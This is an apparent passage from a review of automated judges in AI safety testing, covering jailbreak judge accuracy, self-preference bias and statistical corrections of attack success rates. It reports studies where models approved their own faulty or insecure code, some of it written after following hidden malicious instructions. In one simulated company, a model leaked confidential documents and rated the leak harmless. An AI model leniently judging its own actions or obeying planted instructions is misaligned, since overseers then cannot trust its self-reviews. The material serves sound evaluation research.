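Some studies have found that automated judges agree closely with people on individual answers. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human labels, using the same general model for the five judges that needed one. The first set has 400 answers, including refusals, and the second has 330 answers with the refusals removed. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came next, at 89.5% and 93.0%.

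Both methods break the verdict into smaller questions, and both did better than judges that used the same model to give a more general verdict. JADES came first on both sets of labels. Its own team created the first set, which might have favoured its method, but a rival judge's developers created the second.

The second set also shows why an accuracy figure needs a baseline. Only 73 of its 330 answers were successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time. Its other scores imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly.

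Timm and colleagues report 89.0% agreement, which is also good evidence because it comes from answers by frontier models of 2026. The figure is slightly inflated because they re-examined only the cases where the judge and the human raters had disagreed, and changing a label in those cases could only raise agreement.

Judges do best when the harm is explicit, the rubric asks about specific content, and the answers resemble those in the validation set. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's answers and 88% of Mu's first set, and it came third of six on Mu's second set, which is harder because it has no refusals. But it did little better than chance on the answers that Schwinn and colleagues had selected with another judge. A judge's high accuracy in the paper that introduced it is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on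 a new target model under a new attack.

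## When a model judges its own answers

A judge's mistakes can depend on which model wrote the answer. If a Claude model judges a comparison between Claude and GPT models, it may be more lenient with Claude's answers. Claude's scores would then be too high relative to GPT's, even if the judge is accurate overall.

Two biases can make a model judge its own answers too favorably. Self-preference is a response to the text itself, so it can occur even when nobody tells the judge who wrote which answer. Self-attribution bias occurs when the conversation presents the answer as the judge's own. For example, a coding agent might call a patch risky when a user pastes it into a new chat, but safe when the agent has just written it. Starting a new chat can remove self-attribution bias, but it doesn't affect self-preference, because the text is still in the judge's own style.

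### Recognition and familiarity

In the best-known early experiment on self-preference, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to choose between their own summary of a news article and one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote which. All three tended to favour their own. Differences in quality cannot fully explain this. If two models agreed about quality, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries to each other's would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

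Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in proportion. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

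Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation later that year. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), they found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it because the model tends to generate words it assigns a high probability. On this account, a model can favor its own text without recognizing it, and should also favor text from closely related models that write similarly.

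In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found such a family preference in four families of open-weight models, although no judge scored its own output. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to explain much of the preference, but it may not explain all of it.

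### When the judge's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a test for self-preference needs an independent measure of quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of three outside models. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 70B judged Qwen2.5 72B's answer to be better 50.0% of the time, Qwen judged its own answer to be better 52.3% of the time, and the outside models chose Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time. By that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself, although comparing its verdicts only with Llama's would have suggested mild favouritism. The standard is rough, since the outside models agreed with people on only 74 of a sample of 100 comparisons.

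Awuni and colleagues show that differences in answer quality can badly distort the obvious measure of a judge's bias towards its own family, which compares its support for that family's answers with its support for the others'. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a strong bias of 16.0 percentage points and the Yi judge had almost none, at −0.4. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the experiment and Yi wrote the weakest. The researchers therefore compared different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the others. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across all four families, the figure ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

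Difficult questions cause another problem. A model that cannot solve a maths problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it may be guessing when it votes for its own wrong solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using questions that the judge had got wrong and a rival had got right. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement over the rival's right answer.

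Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to maths problems an average of 33% of its vote and other models' wrong answers slightly more, so it judged these problems poorly but showed no sign of favouring itself. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%, which suggests favouritism, though the test had only 20 suitable questions. Across 16 models and nine datasets, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained when the judge's own answer was not in the comparison. After correcting for this, about half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant, and the clearest remaining cases were mostly larger models.

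### Credit for failed tests

Many current evaluations use a rubric of yes-or-no questions instead of asking which answer is better. One might expect this to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the idea on tasks where a program can check the right verdict, such as whether code passes a test or a text avoids commas. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

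ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both. Of the 12 judges, GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on code. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. For programs by unrelated models, it wrongly passed 1.9% on average, so its ratio was about 20.

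Some of this is because GPT-5 makes subtler mistakes than weaker models do. But on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to pass its own program. It may also have approved a wrong program because it misunderstood the problem in the same way when writing the program and when judging it. That would raise GPT-5's score without being favouritism in the ordinary sense. Roytburg and colleagues checked for something similar by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and their results hardly changed.

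The other judges had ratios between 0.83 and 5.97 on code. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice against more subjective criteria, two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers, while GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100 compared with how it scored other models. HealthBench has no program to check the verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models instead.

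They also examined three possible explanations:

| Property of the judge's own answers | Ratio on code |
| --- | --- |
| Shortest quarter | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 5.32 |
| Judge recognises the answer as its own | 1.88 |
| Judge does not recognise it | 0.72 |

Length may matter because long programs are harder to check. Recognition fits the theory of Panickssery and colleagues, but it made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. Controlling for familiarity did not remove the effect on code. The ratio was still 1.48 when the researchers compared only the texts that each judge found most predictable. The recognition and familiarity results cover only the nine open-weight judges, so they cannot explain GPT-5's result.

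### Experiments that find no self-preference

Żatuchin (October 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models described products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between a model's description and a person's. A model that favours its own text should choose its own description over the person's more often than the general appeal of its writing would predict. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5%. Across all three sets, the models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

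The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, so a large effect is unlikely in this setting. However, the judges never had to choose between two models' texts, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The models did all favor model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

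Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own 4.88 out of 7 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's strictness, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was practically zero.

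A single judge can still be biased even if the average bias across judges is zero. When Chae and colleagues included all ten judges and allowed the bias to vary between them, they again found no significant average effect, but the judges differed substantially. Żatuchin cites a similar result by Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

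Self-preference seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task. It is hard to detect when a judge compares short descriptions or lists, but it can be large when a judge checks long, difficult work that it got wrong itself. In safety tests, an explicit refusal leaves little room for bias, while a long technical answer that may or may not help an attacker leaves much more.

### The same action inside and outside a conversation

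Khullar and colleagues studied self-attribution bias in ten models by changing how they presented an action to the judge. They compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the judge does |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh context | Rates an action that a user presents in a new conversation |
| Same turn | Produces an action and rates it within one response |
| Previous turn | Rates an action that appears as its own earlier response |

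The researchers also varied whether the action actually came from the judge, another model or a person. When it came from another model or a person, they inserted it into the conversation as if the judge had written it, where the setup required this.

In one experiment, the judge rated how likely each code patch was to be correct, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to check. They measured the quality of the ratings by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure from the previous section. Here it is the probability that a random correct patch gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one.

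In a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning the judge rated the incorrect patch above the correct one in about one pair in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about eight pairs in 100) in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 (about 11) in the same-turn arrangement. Ratings of correct patches changed little, but ratings of incorrect patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, rose.

The effect extended beyond correctness to safety. In one experiment, models wrote insecure code after reading malicious instructions hidden in a project's files. They were five times as likely to approve that code when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated the risk of some of these leaks at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just sent the email. Shifts that large in the other direction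 were five to ten times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that more reasoning gave no consistent improvement. Studies of self-preference found no consistent improvement either. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step helped some and made others worse. When Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy improved slightly but self-preference did not fall. A judge can presumably use the extra reasoning to defend its earlier decision as easily as to question it.

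These experiments used short, artificial tasks, and Khullar and colleagues do not know how large the bias would be in a long session where an agent takes hundreds of actions.

### Why fixed examples can miss the problem

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of labelled examples written by people or other models. Self-attribution bias is often weak or absent on such examples. For patches the judge had not written, the AUROC was 0.99 even when they were presented as its own work.

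Suppose a developer tests a judge on 1,000 patches written by others and finds that rejecting every patch rated below 7 stops 95% of the faulty ones. The developer then uses the judge to review patches that the judge has just written. If it rates its own faulty patches two points higher than it would in a fresh context, a patch that would have received a 5 or a 6 gets a 7 or an 8 and is approved. The developer could not have discovered this from the original test, because the judge had written none of those 1,000 patches. A valid test would have the judge generate new patches and rate them in the conversation layout that the developer plans to use.

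Some of the difference between the ratings of outside and self-written code may come from a change of judge. The paper names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but its plot of the ratings shows GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. The fall from 0.99 in a fresh context doesn't have this problem, because only the arrangement changed. The bias can also appear with outside examples. In simulated computer tasks, such as handling scam emails, judges rated outside actions as less risky when the conversation presented those actions as the judge's own.

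### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something made little difference to how it rated the work. In a fresh context, a model's average rating of insecure code typically changed by less than half a point out of 10, depending on whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The large shifts came from the layout of the conversation.

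Chae and colleagues report a clearer effect of labels. They showed judges the same selections of story ingredients labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "another language model" label, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label.

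The two results are closer than they sound. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 7-point scale, while half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 range. Khullar and colleagues call such a shift small because the layout of the conversation had a much bigger effect. Story ideas also leave more room for opinion than insecure code does. In a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, the "own" label raised the overall score of research proposals by only 0.2 out of 10 and slightly lowered their feasibility scores.

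### One judge for its own family and its rivals

None of these experiments had judges decide whether an answer to a harmful request counted as compliance, so their numbers do not carry over directly to a safety comparison. Even the direction of the bias could depend on the rubric. If the judge has to decide whether an answer contains anything harmful, a judge that is lenient toward its own family will miss more of that family's harmful answers and raise its pass rate. But under the StrongREJECT rubric, the judge scores how specific and convincing an answer is. A judge that finds its own text more convincing could rate its own harmful answers as more harmful, which would lower its family's pass rate.

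Suppose the bias makes a judge more lenient toward models from its own family. It grades one model from that family and one from another, and each gives harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests. The judge misses 24% of the outside model's harmful answers, about the same rate as FAR.AI's judge, and is 50% more likely to miss one from the model in its own family. It therefore misses 12 harmful answers from the outside model and 18 from the related one. The reported attack success rates are 38% for the outside model and 32% for the related one, although the two are equally safe.

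Models A and B are further apart, with attack success rates of 46% and 60%. For favouritism to explain the whole gap, the judge would have to miss, for example, 14 of 60 harmful answers from A (23%) and none from B. Most judges in these experiments showed smaller differences, but GPT-5 showed a larger one on code.

A tester can look for such favouritism by having a judge from each family score all the answers:

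| | A's answers flagged | B's answers flagged | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge from A's family | 46 | 60 | 14 points |
| Judge from B's family | 52 | 56 | 4 points |

In this example, the judges are about equally strict overall, but each flags fewer of its own family's answers than the other judge does. If both favour their own family equally, the average gap of nine points is a fair estimate. If only one is biased, the other's figure is better. The tester cannot tell from the table which is true, and would still need people to label some of each model's answers. Few published comparisons allow even this check. In the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, a Claude judge scored Anthropic's conversations with both companies' models.

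Self-attribution bias is less of a concern in an ordinary safety comparison, because the judge usually receives each answer in a fresh context. It matters if a tester asks the target model, later in the same conversation, whether its answer was harmful. If the tester then sends a rival's answers to the same model in a new conversation, only the judging model's own answers benefit from the bias. The bias also matters if an agent has to flag its own dangerous actions during the test.

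### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias is to have the model judge in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues compared judgments of identical actions inside and outside the original conversation, and judges were more accurate outside it. A fresh context is easy to set up, though it takes a little more computation because the judge has to process the material again. The tester should copy over everything the judge needs to understand the action and present it as material from a user.

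Hiding the author's name is even easier, and the label experiments give a good reason to do it, but it cannot stop a judge from recognising or preferring a familiar style. Chen and colleagues tried to remove style differences as well by having another model rewrite all the answers in one style. Before rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts favoured its own answers by 18.7 percentage points more than the outside models' verdicts did. After rewriting, the gap was 7.2 points. Rewriting is riskier in a safety test, because the rewriting model might refuse or drop the harmful details that the judge is supposed to find.

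A judge from a different model family avoids direct self-preference. A different model from the same family is not enough, as GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code by its open-weight relative gpt-oss-120b about 12 times as often as failing code by unrelated models. Even across families, independence is hard to guarantee because developers train models on other models' outputs.

An unbiased judge can still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 12B had an almost perfect ratio of 0.97 on code, but it wrongly passed about 60% of all failed tests, regardless of which model had written the program. GPT-5 was far more accurate on every unrelated model's code. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemma would remove the favouritism but cause many more errors. It would make more sense to keep GPT-5 for the unrelated models' code and find another accurate judge for GPT-5's own, provided that testers check both judges against the same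 standard.

Panels reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from about 20 to 4.2. On the simpler instructions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between the four families. A tester could exclude each judge from votes on its own family, but A and B would then be judged by different panels, and one might be stricter.

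Warning the judge about its bias does not seem to help. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues added such a warning to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), and it corrected none of the biased verdicts. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it reads. One version corrected 97% of the biased verdicts but also overturned about half of the correct ones. Outside testers also cannot steer a closed model.

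An accurate judge from outside all the tested model families is the sensible choice for most safety comparisons. It should see each answer in a fresh context, without the name of the model that wrote it. If no such judge exists, a panel with one member from each tested family is better than a single judge from one of them. Either way, the tester should have people label a sample of answers from every tested model, because labels for one model's answers will not show a judge's bias towards another model.

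## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

The attack success rates of 46% for model A and 60% for model B are based on a judge's verdicts. A tester who knows how often the judge errs on each model can use these rates to estimate how often each model really complied.

### How judge errors produce the observed rate

A judge flags harmful answers that it recognises and harmless answers that it mistakes for harmful ones. Write α for a model's true attack success rate, and T and F for the judge's true and false positive rates on that model's answers. The judge flags a share T of the harmful answers and a share F of the rest, so on average

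observed rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can give two equally safe models different rates. The rates for A and B come from their example, in which both models actually comply with half of the requests and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
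| Harmful answers flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 | 15 |
| All answers flagged | 46 | 60 |
| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 20 |

The true positive rate is 0.76 on A and 0.90 on B, and the false positive rate is 0.16 on A and 0.30 on B. On A, the judge misses 12 harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the observed attack success rate is four points too low. On B, it misses 5 and wrongly flags 15, so the rate is ten points too high. These errors account for the whole 14-point gap. The gap can occur even when the judge is equally accurate on A and B, because both kinds of error reduce accuracy equally, but misses lower the attack success rate and false flags raise it.

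A judge's error rate can differ between the models it judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour typical of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when comparing prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic judge checked the answers for unsupported claims. The judge agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 answers, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. With only 48 answers per type, chance could explain that range. But on 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 percentage points according to the judge and 2.3 according to the reference labels. The reference labels came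 from another language model, so the study can't show which figure was closer to the truth.

A judge with the same error rates on every model still distorts the results. If T is 0.90 and F is 0.05, a model that complies with 1% of requests will have an observed rate of about 5.9%, most of it false positives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias changes at a true rate of F / (F + 1 − T), which is one third for this judge. Models with a true rate below that look less safe than they are, and models above it look safer.

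### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Solving the formula for α gives

corrected rate = (observed rate − F) / (T − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for medical screening, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for B, so the pass rates of 54% and 40% both become 50%.

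Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any error in the observed rate, so a three-point error becomes a five-point error. The divisor, T − F, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. When J is 0.1, a three-point error becomes a 30-point error. When J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about α and the formula has no solution.

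Some real judges come close to this. Qwen2.5 3B, one of the judges Gao tested, flagged 6% of the harmful answers and under 1% of the harmless ones, so its J was about 0.05. One more flagged answer out of 596 would have raised its corrected rate by three points.

The corrected rate can also be negative, as when the judge flags 3% of a model's answers and F is 5%. The usual practice is to report zero instead. This zero means only that the judge flagged no more answers than its false positives could explain, so the model may still sometimes comply.

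Best-of-k rates need separate treatment, because the formula assumes one verdict per request and false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If each request gets 100 answers and the judge's errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will wrongly flag about 63% of requests whose answers are all harmless. F is then 0.63 and J is at most 0.37, even if the judge makes few errors on single answers.

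### Drawing a calibration sample

A tester has to estimate T and F from a *calibration sample*, a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The sample needs harmful answers to estimate T and harmless ones to estimate F. The simplest method is to draw answers at random from the test and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. But if a model complies with 2% of requests, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about four harmful ones, far too few to estimate T.

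Oversampling the answers that the judge flagged gives the tester more harmful answers to label, but it distorts both T and F unless the tester adjusts for it. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers. Of these, 80 are harmful, as are 20 of the other 900, so T is 80% and F is about 2%. The tester labels all 100 flagged answers and a random 100 of the others. That sample will contain only about two of the 20 harmful answers the judge missed, so T will appear to be about 97% and F about 17%. The tester should count each label on an unflagged answer nine times, because the 100 sampled answers represent 900.

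FAR.AI's validation sample of 600 answers combines the two designs. Timm and colleagues took 400 answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often complied with jailbreaks, balanced between answers the judge had flagged and answers it had not. They took 100 answers at random from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely complied. The random samples are a reasonable check for false positives, but they probably contain too few harmful answers to show how many the judge misses.

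### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration sample. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, it uses the standard error

√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + α² T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)

Here r is the observed rate over n test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration sample. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing F and T exactly.

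For model A, the observed rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Correcting it with known error rates widens the margin to 16 points. If the tester estimates those rates from another 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, the margin is about 21 points. If the tester estimates the error rates for model B from a separate sample of the same size, the corrected gap between the models is zero, give or take 29 points. The correction has removed a false difference, but the models could still differ widely.

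If people had labelled the 100 test answers from A directly, the margin of error would have been about 10 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the same number of labels is better used for calibration, assuming that the judge can score unlimited further answers. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, calibration can be better only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, calibration is better for true rates between about 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between about 6% and 94%. Many safety tests of current models have measured rates below 6%, where direct labelling would give a more precise estimate than this correction, even with a judge that is right 95% of the time.

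None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers, was accurate enough for calibration to be the better method. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw verdicts almost never did.

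The division of labels between harmful and harmless answers also matters. For an accurate judge, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/r − 1) × √[F / (1 − T)]

If the judge flags 10% of answers, with F at 5% and T at 80%, the best sample has about 4.5 harmless answers for each harmful one. A random sample would have about 14, because only about 7% of answers are actually harmful. Since T and F are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot sample of about ten harmless and ten harmful answers and use it to plan the rest.

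Some testers only want to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) adapts the method to this case. With T at 90% and F at 5%, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would have an observed rate of 9.25% on average. Testers can therefore claim a true rate below 5% only if the observed rate is below 9.25% by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the test and in the judge's error rates.

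### Prediction-powered inference

A tester can also correct the judge's average error without estimating T and F. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the whole test − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 46% of 10,000 answers as harmful, and people label a random 200 of them. Of those 200, the judge flags 90 (45%) and people find 98 (49%) harmful, so the judge's rate is four points too low. Adding four points to 46% gives a corrected rate of 50%.

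PPI does not divide by J, so a poor judge does less damage. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate on the sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the whole test − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. If the verdicts are close to random, λ is near zero and the estimate is almost the same as the pass rate from the human labels alone.

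Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even basic PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, using human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons with each. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Using only the human labels, 41 to 49 per pair of models, would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added little or no precision.

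PPI requires the calibration sample to be a random draw from the test. Suppose T is 0.90 and F is 0.10, and a tester reuses labels from an older model that complied with 25% of requests. The judge flagged 30% of that model's answers, five points too many. The new model complies with 50% of requests and the judge flags 50%, which is correct, but PPI still subtracts five points and gives 45%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 50%, because T and F have not changed. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason.

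Some judges give a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrated such scores directly and got intervals one-ninth as wide as the Rogan–Gladen method's. But Rogan–Gladen worked better when the share of positive cases differed between the calibration sample and the test.

### One calibration sample for two models

Estimating T and F once and using them for every target model can widen a false gap between models, as the example of A and B shows. If the tester measures the judge on A's answers and applies the same rates to B, A's corrected rate is 50% and B's is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Measuring the judge on B's answers, or on an equal mixture, gives the same 23-point gap. Using the same T and F for both models divides the observed gap by J.

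Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a judge marked their work. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
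| Rogan–Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the models wrongly. Correcting them with the shared sample more than doubled the false lead, and the interval still excluded zero. Correcting them with separate samples almost removed the false lead, but the interval was too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the better model's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. The judge was very poor on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

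Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, and treating a large difference as a warning against using a shared sample. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared sample will work. J is 0.60 for both A and B, yet a shared sample fails badly because T and F are each 14 points higher on B. Fiedler also found that a shared sample made one model falsely appear ahead in mathematics, where the models were practically tied and the difference in J was not statistically clear. Testers should therefore compare T and F separately between models.

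Separate samples of labels have to be large to give a precise comparison. When Crayton corrected a comparison of two prompts using 48 labels for each prompt, the estimated difference was 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). With reference labels for all 300 matched cases, the difference was 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8).

For a test the size of A and B's, it would make more sense for people to label all 200 answers. If there are thousands of answers, PPI++ with a random sample from each model is probably the best choice. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is most useful when the labels come from another test and the tester has good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same in both.

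### Multiplying by precision alone

Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it too. This correction removes false positives but does not restore the harmful answers the judge missed, so it gives T × α instead of α. Precision is 38/46 for A and 45/60 for B, so the corrected rates are 38% and 45%. Both are below the true 50%, and half of the false gap between them remains.

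Its value depends on how many harmful answers the judge misses, as Gao's own data show. People found 45% of the 596 answers harmful.

| Judge | Observed rate | Observed rate × precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses only 3% of the harmful answers. It hardly changes the Qwen judges' rates, which are far too low before correction. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix the problem of harmful answers that a judge misses.

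Precision also changes with the true rate, even when the judge behaves the same way. With T at 0.90 and F at 0.05, precision is 95% when half of the answers are harmful and 49% when 5% are. Correcting a safe model's attack success rate with the precision from a balanced validation set will therefore leave the rate far too high. The choice of sample also affects precision, which for one type of prompt in Crayton's study was 63% on a sample with extra difficult cases and 97% on a balanced one.

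*A Coin Flip for Safety* could not have made the full correction, because people labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged. If people also label a random sample of the unflagged answers, the tester can add the missing share:

corrected rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × harmful share among unflagged answers

For A, this is 0.46 × 38/46 + 0.54 × 12/54 = 0.50.

### Problems that no formula fixes

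All these corrections estimate the rate that the human labellers would have found if they had labelled every answer. If the labellers have no clear definition of harm, it is unclear what the corrected rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to discuss a judge's accuracy before defining what counts as success. Suppose one team counts a general description of a dangerous process as harmful and another requires usable steps. They will measure different values of T and F for the same judge, and the formula will turn the same verdicts into two different rates.

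Labellers who share a definition can still disagree about particular answers. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the answers in FAR.AI's sample and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The formulas treat the final labels as correct, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from such disagreements, which can be large compared with the difference under study. Crayton's two reference models disagreed on fewer than 5% of 1,200 answers, but the difference between two prompts was 7.0 points using one model's labels and 10.7 using the other's.

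A correction also becomes invalid when the judge's error rates change. A new attack can change the style of a model's answers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the effect on the judge depends on the combination of attack and model. Labels from one attack therefore may not apply to another, even for the same model. With 100 labels for each combination, comparing two models under five attacks takes 1,000 labels, and a sixth attack adds 200.

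## When models and developers report their own results

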